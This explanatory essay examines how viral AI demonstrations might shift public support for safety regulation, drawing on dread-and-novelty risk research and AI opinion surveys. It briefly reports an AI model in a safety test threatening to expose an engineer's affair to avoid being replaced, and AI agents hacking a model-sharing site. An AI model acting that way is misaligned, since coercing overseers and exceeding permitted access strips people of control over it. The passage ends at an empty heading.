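# How viral AI demonstrations affect public support for safety regulation

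## What is being asked about viral AI demonstrations?

A viral AI demonstration is a widely shared display of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Companies stage some to impress people, researchers stage others as warnings, and some are unplanned. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, was an early and very widely shared example. Governments have been debating how strictly to regulate AI, and what voters want is part of that debate. It is an open question whether seeing a striking demonstration makes people want more safety regulation, less, or the same amount with more urgency.

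### Showpieces, safety tests and incidents

A *showpiece* is a demonstration meant to impress, such as a game match, a product launch or a generated video. In a post on the social network X on 15 February 2024, OpenAI shared clips from Sora, a model that turns written descriptions into video. Zhou, Choudhry and colleagues (2024), in *Sora is Incredible and Scary*, counted 94.3 million views and nearly ten thousand comments on the post by early March.

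Researchers set up a *safety test* to find or show dangerous behaviour. In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported a test in which it placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional office. Emails there implied that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

An *incident* is an unplanned event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes real harm. In one incident, OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face over multiple days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the hack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

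These labels classify displays by how they came about, not by how audiences feel about them. If "safety test" meant "frightening display", the definition would already settle whether safety tests frighten people. Showpieces can frighten people too. Microsoft launched its chatbot Bing Chat in February 2023 to show off a new kind of search engine, and within days users were sharing conversations in which it had insulted and threatened them.

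An expert's warning on its own differs from a demonstration because it gives people nothing to look at. In March 2023, for example, an open letter with many well-known signatories asked AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months. Readers could only choose whether to take the signatories' word for the danger. Even so, in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a long overview of surveys, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) suggest that calls for a pause could shift views considerably while the story is in the news. This complicates research on demonstrations, because many experts usually comment on a big one, and it is then hard to know whether the demonstration or the commentary changed people's views.

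### Dread, novelty and the other things a demonstration can carry

Psychologists who study risk ask people to judge hazardous activities and technologies, and Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reviews this work. Two qualities matter most here. *Dread* is, roughly, the feeling that something could hurt many people and that nobody could stop it. *Novelty* is the feeling that it is new, hard to see and poorly understood, even by scientists. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives everyday examples. A plane crash frightens people more than heart disease, which kills far more people but one at a time. Nuclear power and industrial chemicals are frightening partly because they are hard to understand, and new technologies partly because too little is known about them yet.

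One demonstration can easily involve both dread and novelty. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaks into a hospital's computers, and its developer cannot explain why. The break-in causes the dread, and the lack of an explanation makes it novel. A demonstration can also have one without the other. Sora's clip of puppies playing in the snow was new to nearly everyone who watched it, but it showed nothing obvious to dread.

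Zhou and colleagues read 292 comments from four posts (two about Sora's videos, one comparing them with another company's images, and one by an artist complaining of copying). Some people were amazed by the Sora videos, and some announced the end of Hollywood, though it isn't always clear whether they were sorry about it. One looked forward to making a video full of celebrities, others complained that the dog's fur was wrong, and one wrote, "Sora is incredible and scary." Zhou and colleagues had excluded the short, uninformative comments, which were the large majority, so their sample is good evidence that all these reactions occurred but poor evidence of how common each one was.

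Research on sharing gives a reason to expect this mix. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011) tracked 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page over three months in 2008, a fifth of which reached the paper's list of most e-mailed articles. Articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to make the list, sad ones were less likely to, and positive articles did better overall than negative ones. The study attributes this to arousal, which makes people more likely to act, including by sharing. It covered newspaper readers sending e-mails, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to people reposting video clips today. Still, going viral is probably a sign that a demonstration stirred people up, though not necessarily that it alarmed them.

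### Which rules count as safety regulation

"Regulation" can mean almost anything in a poll. Five measures count here:

- **Independent testing.** Outside experts check a powerful system for dangerous abilities.
- **Incident reporting.** Companies must tell the authorities when a system causes harm or nearly does.
- **Licensing.** A company needs permission before it builds or releases certain systems.
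- **Slowing or pausing development.** Work on more powerful systems goes ahead more slowly, or stops for a time.
- **Bans.** Nobody may build certain systems, either at all or until someone has proved them safe.

Most of these were popular well before the incidents of 2026. In an October 2023 poll gathered by Dreksler and colleagues, 76% of British and 73% of American adults agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. In July 2023, 64% of US voters supported a package of licences, evaluations and audits for AI producers, and that August 57% of US adults felt that development should stop until a global ethical framework was in place. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, three-quarters of whom wanted strong regulation, with oversight like that for medicines. The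 institute campaigns for such rules and organised the 2023 pause letter, so its questions deserve careful reading, though its result is in line with the other polls.

The list excludes copyright law, retraining for workers and labels on AI-generated content. Some people commenting on Sora wanted the law to require such labels, so a viral demonstration could create demand for rules without increasing support for any of the five measures above.

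### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Someone who claims that a demonstration "changed public opinion" could mean that it changed any of four things. *Perceived risk* is how dangerous people think AI is. *Support* is the share of people who say they favour a regulatory measure when asked. *Strength of support* is how firmly they favour it. *Salience* is how important they think AI is compared with other issues, such as prices or health care.

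Perceived risk and support for regulation tend to go together, but a person can have one without the other. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked about the two separately. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it requires regulation. However, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may see no point in a new regulator if they doubt the government's ability to regulate. In a British poll from May 2023 that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 69% had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively. Many people who like AI also want it regulated. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* describes broad support for regulation among publics with mixed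 feelings about AI.

Headline polling figures tend to leave out how strongly people support a policy. In a July 2023 Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans agreed that Congress should turn AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into law, with 37% agreeing strongly and 34% somewhat. If a frightening incident had led everyone who agreed somewhat to agree strongly, the headline figure would still have been 71%.

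Polls on AI policy leave out salience more often than any other outcome. AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed US polls up to September 2023, found that people considered other issues and threats more important than AI. In most polls, respondents can favour licensing without giving up anything for it, or even having thought about it before being asked. Dreksler and colleagues note that too little research has examined how people weigh AI policy against other political issues, or whether their views on it affect their political behaviour.

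Even support is hard to measure. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% of the US public supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question was about opposition, for a total of 108%. Some people seem to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, so a small difference between two polls with different wording is very weak evidence that support differs.

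### Raise, lower, or rearrange

The obvious prediction is that viral demonstrations raise support for safety regulation. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay for people who work on AI safety, makes a version of this prediction. Its author looks forward to more public AI scares like Bing Chat, because powerful and complex systems that scare people could shift the public debate. The author also thinks safety advocates could easily mishandle the opportunity, and doesn't want them to become fear-mongers. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where views on regulation have responded strongly to perceived risks and prominent events. They expect opinion on AI to keep changing as people experience its effects.

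Others would predict the reverse, at least for showpieces. People often judge risks and benefits together by a single good or bad feeling, a habit psychologists call the *affect heuristic*. When the feeling improves, the benefits look larger and the risks look smaller. Dreksler and colleagues note that this may influence how people answer questions about AI. On this view, a delightful video could make AI seem safer even if it contains no information about safety, and people who feel safer may want fewer rules.

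The third possibility is that demonstrations mainly change salience. When about three-quarters of the public already favours independent testing, support has little room to rise (a *ceiling effect*). AI has far more room to rise on the list of issues people care about, and that change may well matter more to a politician deciding what to spend a year on.

Pollsters can tell these predictions apart if they ask the right questions. If demonstrations mostly affect salience, AI should move up the ranking of issues while support for licensing stays about the same. A poll that asks only about licensing would miss this effect. Average support can also stay flat because opposite changes cancel out. If Sora's clips charmed half of their viewers and unnerved the rest, support could rise in one group and fall equally in the other.

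### What polls and experiments can show about cause

A single poll can show how many people favour a measure and whether those people also tend to see AI as risky, but not whether a demonstration caused either view. People who have watched many alarming clips may want regulation because of the clips, or they may have sought out the clips because they were already worried.

A *survey experiment* gets around this by randomizing what people see. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of invented regulatory proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first. Because the researchers randomized that feature, they can treat the difference as its effect. People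 who see AI as risky preferred safety by a wider margin, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign people's views of the risk.

To test a demonstration in this way, researchers would show a clip to a randomly chosen half of the participants and then ask everyone the same questions. But watching a clip because a survey requires it is different from having three friends send it to you, and participants in most such studies answer the questions minutes after watching. If the demonstration has already gone viral, much of the comparison group has probably seen it too.

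A *before-and-after comparison* studies a real demonstration by comparing answers to the same question from before and after it. The first difficulty is sampling error. A poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of more than four, so a three-point rise after a demonstration could easily be due to chance. The second is that opinion may have been changing already. Dreksler and colleagues report that the share of Americans who thought AI needed regulation rose from 57% in 2020 to 66% in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Someone comparing only the 2020 figure with one from 2023 might have credited ChatGPT with a rise that began before its release.

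A demonstration's effect is best measured against the earlier trend, which requires asking the same questions over a long period. Ideally, the survey would also include a comparison group that the demonstration did not reach. Germany had a detailed monthly survey from 2020 to 2024 that could show such trends. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no similar tracker for the United States, and they listed the effect of large-scale AI disasters on public opinion as an open question.

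## Why would dread and novelty make people want stricter rules?

The prediction that frightening demonstrations create demand for regulation comes from research on older technologies, especially nuclear power. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, traces this research to 1969, when Chauncey Starr compared the risks and benefits of common industries and activities to find out how much risk society accepts. He concluded that people tolerate roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from equally beneficial things they don't choose, such as food preservatives. His method assumed that society had already found about the right balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues, including Slovic and Lichtenstein, dropped that assumption and asked people what they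 thought of the risks and benefits.

### How ratings become factors

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes in detail the 1978 questionnaire that its study repeated. The original participants were members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and their husbands. They received a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged the risks and others the benefits. Those judging risk gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest against it, so an item twenty times as risky got 200. Everyone then decided whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be. They also rated each item on nine seven-point scales, including whether the risk was new or old, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people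 could think about it calmly or dreaded it "on the level of a gut reaction".

The researchers averaged the answers for each hazard on each scale and looked for scales that went together. For example, people usually rated the hazards they considered voluntary as controllable and well known too. A *correlation* measures how closely two ratings move together. It is 1 when they rise in perfect step, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. If several scales are highly correlated, researchers can use *factor analysis* to replace them with a single score, called a factor, without losing much information. Two factors captured most of the information in the nine scales.

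This approach is called the *psychometric paradigm*. People rate many hazards on many qualities, and researchers look for the factors behind the ratings. Slovic and his colleagues later extended it to 18 qualities, and *Perception of risk* includes a map of 81 hazards based on them. Two main factors emerged again. *Dread risk* combines lack of control, a feeling of dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. *Unknown risk*, or novelty, combines newness, effects that people can't observe, delayed harm, and poor understanding by both scientists and the people exposed. Some studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

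Radioactive waste and DNA technology scored high on both dread and novelty. Microwave ovens scored high only on novelty, nerve gas scored high only on dread, and bicycles scored low on both. Dread in the everyday sense is only one part of the dread-risk factor, so a technology can score higher on that factor just by coming to look less controllable.

Nuclear power shows why the researchers thought they needed such a map. League members and college students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while members of the Active Club, a business and professional group, ranked it eighth and experts ranked it twentieth. Experts ranked motor vehicles first and X-rays seventh, while League members ranked X-rays twenty-second. Slovic and colleagues explain that experts' judgements of risk closely follow the number of people a hazard kills each year. Laypeople can estimate annual deaths fairly well if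 asked, but they also consider other things when they judge risk.

In *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by three psychologists, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. Nuclear power also scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality the researchers asked about, while X-rays, which also involve radiation, did not.

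### Dread and the demand for regulation

According to Slovic and colleagues, dread risk was the best predictor of how laypeople wanted society to treat a hazard. The higher a hazard's dread risk, the riskier people thought it was, and the more they wanted its risks reduced and strictly regulated. Across the 30 original hazards, the average rating of risk correlated 0.68 with dread, 0.71 with how likely an accident was to be fatal, and only 0.05 with familiarity. Perceived risk correlated 0.81 with the desire to reduce it. The questionnaire described an unacceptable risk as one that called for "serious action, such as legislation", so the desire to reduce a risk was close to support for a law.

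The psychologists measured this association but didn't establish why it exists. A plausible reason is that a regulator looks like the obvious remedy when people can't protect themselves and others are making the decisions. A cyclist can wear a helmet and avoid busy roads, but somebody who lives near a reactor can do very little about a meltdown and may get little of the benefit from the plant. Novelty is a less direct reason to want regulation, since a new kind of microwave oven can be mysterious without leaving its owner helpless.

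If this is right, a viral AI demonstration can increase demand for regulation without harming anyone. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed the averages from Slovic's larger survey and found that a hazard's expected death toll had almost no effect on how much people dreaded it, though it strongly affected how risky they thought it was. The effect of a demonstration should therefore depend on whether it makes AI look harder to control or more capable of catastrophe. Sora's video of puppies shouldn't do this, but the test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair should, because the model was acting against the people in charge of it.

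This inference has a gap, though, because the survey compared different hazards at one time, while a demonstration changes how people see a single hazard over time. People may want stricter rules for nerve gas than for bicycles without wanting stricter rules for AI whenever they see something new and alarming about it.

### Why a small accident can alarm more than a deadly one

The other finding concerns single events. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths but led to stricter regulation of the industry. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people saw it as a warning of future accidents, because experts who hadn't foreseen this one might not understand reactors well enough to control them. *Signal potential* is the extent to which people take an event as a warning of similar or worse events to come.

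One study asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. Five involved familiar processes, including a bus that skidded on ice and killed 27 people, and a meteorite that hit a stadium and killed 4,000. The other five suggested that something was wrong with a whole system, including a partial meltdown that released radiation inside a nuclear plant and killed one person, and a steering failure in a new model of car that killed three. The women thought that accidents with more deaths caused more suffering and grief. But the number of deaths was unrelated to how worried they expected to be over the next few days, how many people they thought should hear about the accident, or how much effort and money they thought should go into investigating it and preventing another. Those answers depended on how much the women learned about the hazard from the accident.

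That study had only 21 participants, but a second study linked the result to the map of hazards. Seventy-eight students considered 30 hazards from across the map and rated how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning to society. This rating, called signal potential, had a correlation of 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with novelty, and 0.92 with the two combined. Squaring the first two correlations shows that dread accounted for about a third of the variation in signal potential and novelty for about half. Novelty had little to do with how risky people thought a hazard was, but it predicted better than dread whether they would see a small accident as a warning.

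On this account, a harmless AI demonstration could be a powerful signal if people already see AI as dreadful and poorly understood, which surveys about AI itself would have to establish. The closest comparison is probably the car with faulty steering. Unlike a skidding bus, a car with a design fault gives people information about every car of that model. Millions of people may use copies of the same AI model, so when one copy deceives its developers, it is reasonable to wonder about the rest. The signal should therefore be weaker if a developer can show that a break-in happened because somebody misconfigured a test, and that the same mistake can't happen elsewhere, because people then learn less about AI in general.

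The comparison works less well for showpieces, because the accidents in both studies were all fatal and none was staged to impress an audience. A student who sees a fatal laboratory accident as a warning about genetic engineering may not see an astonishing AI video as a warning about AI. The comparison is also limited for safety tests and incidents, because the studies measured worry, attention, and the effort people wanted society to make. These are closer to perceived risk and salience than to support for a particular measure such as licensing. Someone could want a thorough investigation of an AI break-in and still oppose licences for AI companies.

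### What is true of hazards may not be true of people

For nearly all of these correlations, the psychologists averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard, such as bicycles or pesticides, and then compared the hazards. A correlation between averages doesn't show that the people who dread a hazard most want the strictest rules for it. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each rate three hazards from 1 to 7 on how much they dread them and how strict they want the rules to be.

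| | Bicycles | Pesticides | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | dread 1, rules 3 | dread 3, rules 5 | dread 5, rules 7 |
| Ben | dread 2, rules 2 | dread 4, rules 4 | dread 6, rules 6 |
| Carla | dread 3, rules 1 | dread 5, rules 3 | dread 7, rules 5 |
| Average | dread 2, rules 2 | dread 4, rules 4 | dread 6, rules 6 |

In the averages in the bottom row, dread and strictness rise together, with a correlation of 1. In the AI column, the correlation between people is −1. Carla dreads AI most but wants the mildest rules for it. Maybe she distrusts government, while Ana likes strict rules for everything. A researcher who had only the averages couldn't detect the negative correlation between people.

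Real ratings show the same problem in a less extreme form. Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 95 laypeople, calculating the correlations between individuals for each hazard separately. The correlation between dread and perceived risk, which had been 0.68 across hazards, fell to an average of 0.19. For nuclear power it was 0.24, which means that dread accounted for about 6% of the differences in how risky people thought nuclear power was. The correlation between perceived risk and wanting the risk reduced fell less, from 0.81 to an average of 0.43, and was 0.58 for nuclear power. So people who saw a hazard as riskier usually wanted more done about it, but how much they dreaded it was a weak predictor of how risky they thought it was.

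Slovic and colleagues expected low figures and called the result "modest support" for their theory. Careless answers matter more when responses aren't averaged, and some people avoid the ends of a scale whatever they feel. Also, if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do, even if dread is the reason they all think it risky. An earlier survey avoided this problem by recruiting people likely to disagree about nuclear power, including Sierra Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Many of the relationships found when comparing hazards also appeared when comparing its 367 respondents.

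Lennart Sjöberg, of the Stockholm School of Economics, criticized the psychometric model much more harshly. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he reports that the model explains only around 20% of the variance (the variation in people's ratings) when researchers use raw data. In an earlier paper, *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, he gives a similar figure for perceived risk and a lower one for whether people find a risk acceptable, and attributes the model's reputation to a "statistical illusion" created by averaging. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he adds that novelty matters little, that researchers have measured dread badly, and that the model leaves most of the variation in policy attitudes unexplained. He also argues that replications don't help if they repeat the same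 misleading method.

That last point is good, but so are some of the replies to Sjöberg. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) points out that most studies that stopped averaging had also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people, so it was unclear which change had weakened the results. In the invented table, reading along Carla's row involves no averaging but still compares hazards, and she wants stricter rules for the ones she dreads more. When researchers analysed real ratings of ecological hazards this way, they lost much less explanatory power than studies without averaging often report. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) then compared people directly and found that factors like the classic ones explained more about individuals than researchers had thought.

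Another response is to keep individual differences in the analysis from the start. In *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and Kiers (2005) used a questionnaire to ask people in Switzerland to judge 26 hazards on nine qualities. The usual method averages the answers across people. Siegrist and colleagues instead analysed people, hazards and qualities together, and related the differences between people to other characteristics, such as how trusting they were in general. They concluded that researchers should more often use methods that allow for individual differences. This matters for a viral demonstration because two people can watch the same clip with quite different existing ideas about the technology.

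Averages can be useful for predicting polls, since a poll result is also an average. If an AI break-in raised everyone's dread by one point, Carla's distrust of government and Ana's fondness for rules would stay the same, so they wouldn't hide any effect on the poll. But the strong correlations come from comparing hazards, such as nuclear power and bicycles, and the weak ones come from comparing people, such as Carla and Ana. Neither comparison measures how Carla's views on regulation change when her own dread of AI rises. Only a study that changes people's dread of AI, or tracks it over time, could measure that.

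### Repeating the study 35 years later

In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber asked Americans they had recruited online the 1978 questions, and 75 gave usable answers. The ranking of the 30 items by risk had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two years. Two factors again captured most of the variation in the nine scales (84%, against 80% in 1978). Unknown risk was still the larger factor, but its share of the variation had fallen from 59% to 47%, while dread's had risen from 21% to 37%. The dread factor now also included lack of control and involuntary exposure.

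The link between perceived risk and wanting more safety was found in 1978 but not in 2013. In 1978, perceived risk correlated with how much safer people wanted each item to be, at 0.75 in the group that had first rated benefits and 0.66 in the group that had first rated risks. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too low to distinguish from chance with 30 items. People rated handguns the riskiest item of all, yet on average they found the current level of risk from handguns acceptable. This casts some doubt on the claim that alarm leads to demands for regulation, because people can evidently think something is very dangerous and not want it made safer.

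Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that the change may have occurred because many of the 30 items had become safer, partly through regulation, and participants now thought science understood the risks of nearly all of them. The share of judgements that an item should be safer had fallen from 50% to 26%. AI in 2026 is hardly in that position, so the old relationship might still hold for it. Some of the 2013 answers are also hard to explain. Participants who had rated risks wanted skiing to be about twelve times safer on average, but were content with smoking as it was. With only 75 people and such odd answers, the missing correlation is little more than a reason to doubt the theory.

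In the newest replication, *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) surveyed 382 people about 24 activities and technologies, including some linked to current worries such as global warming and fake news. They found the two factors again in the averages, but only modest support for them in individual answers. They also found that people who saw large benefits in something tended very strongly to see small risks in it. Gregory and Mendelsohn had found a similar pattern in the older averages, where personal benefits went with both lower dread and lower perceived risk. A demonstration that makes AI look useful as well as uncontrollable could therefore push people's judgements of risk in both directions.

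Novelty has been a weaker predictor of perceived risk than dread. In Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis, people dreaded newer hazards more, but newness had no significant effect once the model included other qualities, such as the threat to future generations. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that hazards higher on the unknown factor seemed *less* risky, although newer hazards seemed riskier when they held the other eight scales constant. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. The nine classic scales predicted 82% of the variation in average perceived risk, but one component accounted for most of that, and the second didn't match the old unknown factor. The division into dread and novelty may be partly a result of the short lists of hazards in earlier studies.

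Neither of these two later studies measured whether people would see a small accident as a warning, the judgment for which novelty had mattered most. Nuclear power suggests that perceptions of unknown risk can fall over time while dread stays high. In 1978 it was an outlier on both factors. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk, but people still gave it the highest rating for dread. If AI follows the same pattern, people may stop treating each new incident as a warning long before they stop wanting strict rules.

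## Is AI seen as a dreaded and unfamiliar risk, and do those who see it so want regulation?

The theory applies to AI only if people see AI much as they saw nuclear power in 1978, as something that could cause a catastrophe, that nobody can fully control and that even scientists don't understand well. Surveys leave little doubt that many people think AI is risky, but researchers have mostly asked for a single rating of risk, which makes it harder to tell whether people dread AI or find it unfamiliar in the theory's sense.

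### The uses of AI that people find riskiest

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, from raising living standards to seeing humans as a threat. Each person rated a random 15 of these on six-point scales for likelihood, risk, usefulness and whether they were good or bad overall. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany.

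The researchers converted the scales to run from −100 to 100. The public's average risk rating was 35, and the experts' was 19. The table shows the five possibilities the public rated riskiest, then some others for comparison.

| In ten years, AI ... | Public's risk rating | Experts' risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 78 |
| supervises our private life | 67 | 65 |
| determines warfare | 66 | 72 |
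| judges legal cases | 65 | 40 |
| makes political decisions | 63 | 55 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57 | 44 |
| writes news independently | 50 | 70 |
| destroys humanity | 42 | 31 |
| drives cars independently | 36 | −11 |
| keeps elderly people company in conversation | −6 | −23 |

The top five all involve power over people who can't easily refuse it, which sounds a lot like the lack of control in the dread factor. The experts were even more worried than the public about crime and warfare, but much less worried about AI judging legal cases. The team recruited the experts partly through its own contacts, so they may not represent the whole field.

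Perceived benefits mattered more than perceived risks to people's overall opinions. Across the 71 statements, benefit and risk ratings together predicted 96% of the variation in how positively the public judged each one, with a weight of 0.71 for benefit and −0.50 for risk. Patterns across hazards often weaken when researchers compare people instead, but when Brauner and colleagues compared members of the public, risk and benefit still predicted 82% of the variation. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts.

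Figures this high are a little suspicious, because someone who quickly rates a statement as risky, useless and bad may be reporting the same gut reaction three times. People who gave higher risk ratings also tended to give lower benefit ratings, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public, as the affect heuristic predicts. The analysis also doesn't include support for regulation. Its weights describe what makes people like AI, and people may consider different things when deciding whether it needs rules.

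### Risk ratings are a poor measure of dread

In the table, the public rated AI writing the news by itself as riskier than AI destroying humanity, even though nothing could be more catastrophic or fatal than the end of humanity. Participants probably rated that outcome lower because they thought it unlikely. A single risk rating mixes how likely something is with how bad it would be, so it isn't a measure of dread.

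In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to judge the likelihood and impact of 18 risks separately. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do much more damage. Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more damaging than experts did, and were keener to slow or pause AI development. This is fairly direct evidence that voters see catastrophic potential in AI. But because the study compared voters with experts, it doesn't show that the voters who expected the worst damage were the ones who wanted to slow development.

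Risk ratings also leave out feelings. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which introduces a questionnaire about threats from AI, treats seeing a threat as necessary but not sufficient for fear. A person can rate AI warfare as extremely risky and still think about it quite calmly, whereas the 1978 question about dread was specifically about whether people could stay calm. Gabbiadini (2024) found two opposing dimensions in how people perceive AI, its social risk and its social value. The study was designed to measure those two, so it can't show whether dread and novelty would have emerged from a wider set of questions.

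That people dread AI is therefore mostly an inference. These studies contain good evidence that people think AI could be catastrophic and some evidence that they worry about control, but very little about gut feelings or whether people think AI's risks fall on those who get few of its benefits.

### Slowing down or banning AI

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, linked perceived risk to policy support using a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. They measured perceived risk by asking how strongly people agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm them personally, other people in the US and future generations. They measured support for slowing AI with three questions about government regulation and public campaigns. Three more questions asked about banning smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough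 to train it, and the development of sentient robots or AIs.

The researchers then estimated how well each attitude predicted support, holding constant the other attitudes and characteristics such as age, income and politics. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how spread out people's answers are. For perceived risk and both kinds of support, one standard deviation was about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale.

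| One standard deviation more of ... | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| trust in government to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor. Demographics and trust together accounted for 28% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 20% for bans, and adding perceived risk brought both figures to 46%. If the relationship were entirely causal, a demonstration that raised everyone's perceived risk by a third of a point on the seven-point scale would increase support for slowing AI by about a sixth of a point, which two ordinary polls could easily miss.

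The results for trust depend heavily on what the researchers hold constant. On a single question about trust in governments, people who trusted them more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28). This is probably because people who trust governments usually also trust AI companies and AI itself. When Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar trust in AI companies and AI, the relationship became slightly positive (0.09).

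### Safety or innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between invented policy proposals. Each participant saw nine pairs, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one proposal from every pair. A computer combined each proposal's features at random, which makes the study a *conjoint experiment*.

People chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals. This 12-point gap was around four times as large as the gap between rules developed by governments and by technology firms, or between international and national rules. The preference for safety was more than 20 points in the United Kingdom and Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil, but only 3 in India and 1 in China, which is too little to rule out chance.

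The Chinese participants were also the most optimistic about AI, yet they agreed more strongly than anyone else that it requires regulation. A habit of giving high ratings may partly explain this, since they also rated all the invented proposals higher than people elsewhere did. Still, the result suggests that people can want a technology regulated without fearing it.

Before the experiment, participants said whether they saw AI as more of an opportunity or a risk, and how predictable they found its consequences for society. People who saw AI as a risk and people who found its consequences unpredictable both preferred safety by a wider margin. In all three areas, people who expected AI to affect them badly also preferred safety more strongly than people who expected it to affect them well.

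The relationship between perceived risk and wanting regulation at all was weaker. Lundgren and Tallberg used a seven-point question about whether AI requires regulation. Other things being equal, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity. Surprisingly, people who saw it as neither scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw it as an opportunity. Perhaps the people in the middle just didn't think AI was very important.

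This helps explain why the correlation between perceived risk and support was only 0.11 here, but 0.60 for slowing AI in the American survey. The policies also differ. An AI enthusiast can easily agree that AI requires regulation, but is unlikely to want it slowed or banned. If that's right, an alarming demonstration should raise support for pauses and bans more than support for regulation in general.

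### When nine in ten already want rules

In a German telephone survey from June 2023, about 90% of 1,506 participants wanted legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect attitudes and the probability of each attitude depends on those with arrows pointing to it. One path ran from the fear that AI will become uncontrollable to the view that the European Union's planned AI rules weren't strict enough, and then to support for legal requirements.

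Among people who strongly feared losing control, 48% thought the EU rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of people who strongly rejected that fear. But the two groups hardly differed on whether there should be legal requirements. Combining the probabilities along the path gives support of about 91% in the fearful group and 88% in the other, a ceiling effect. A poll that asked only whether AI needs rules would have missed nearly all of the link between fear and how strict people wanted the rules to be.

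Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear of losing control explains 87.7% of the variance in views on the EU rules and 0.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements. The contrast is informative, but 87.7% can't be a share of all the differences between people, because the study's own probabilities imply that fear accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether people thought the rules weren't strict enough. The percentages are more useful for ranking the influences within the network.

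It is also unclear how much thought participants had given these views. Only 23% had heard of the EU rules, but 92% gave an opinion on how strict those rules were. Many may simply have been expressing how they felt about AI.

### Why more dread might not mean more support

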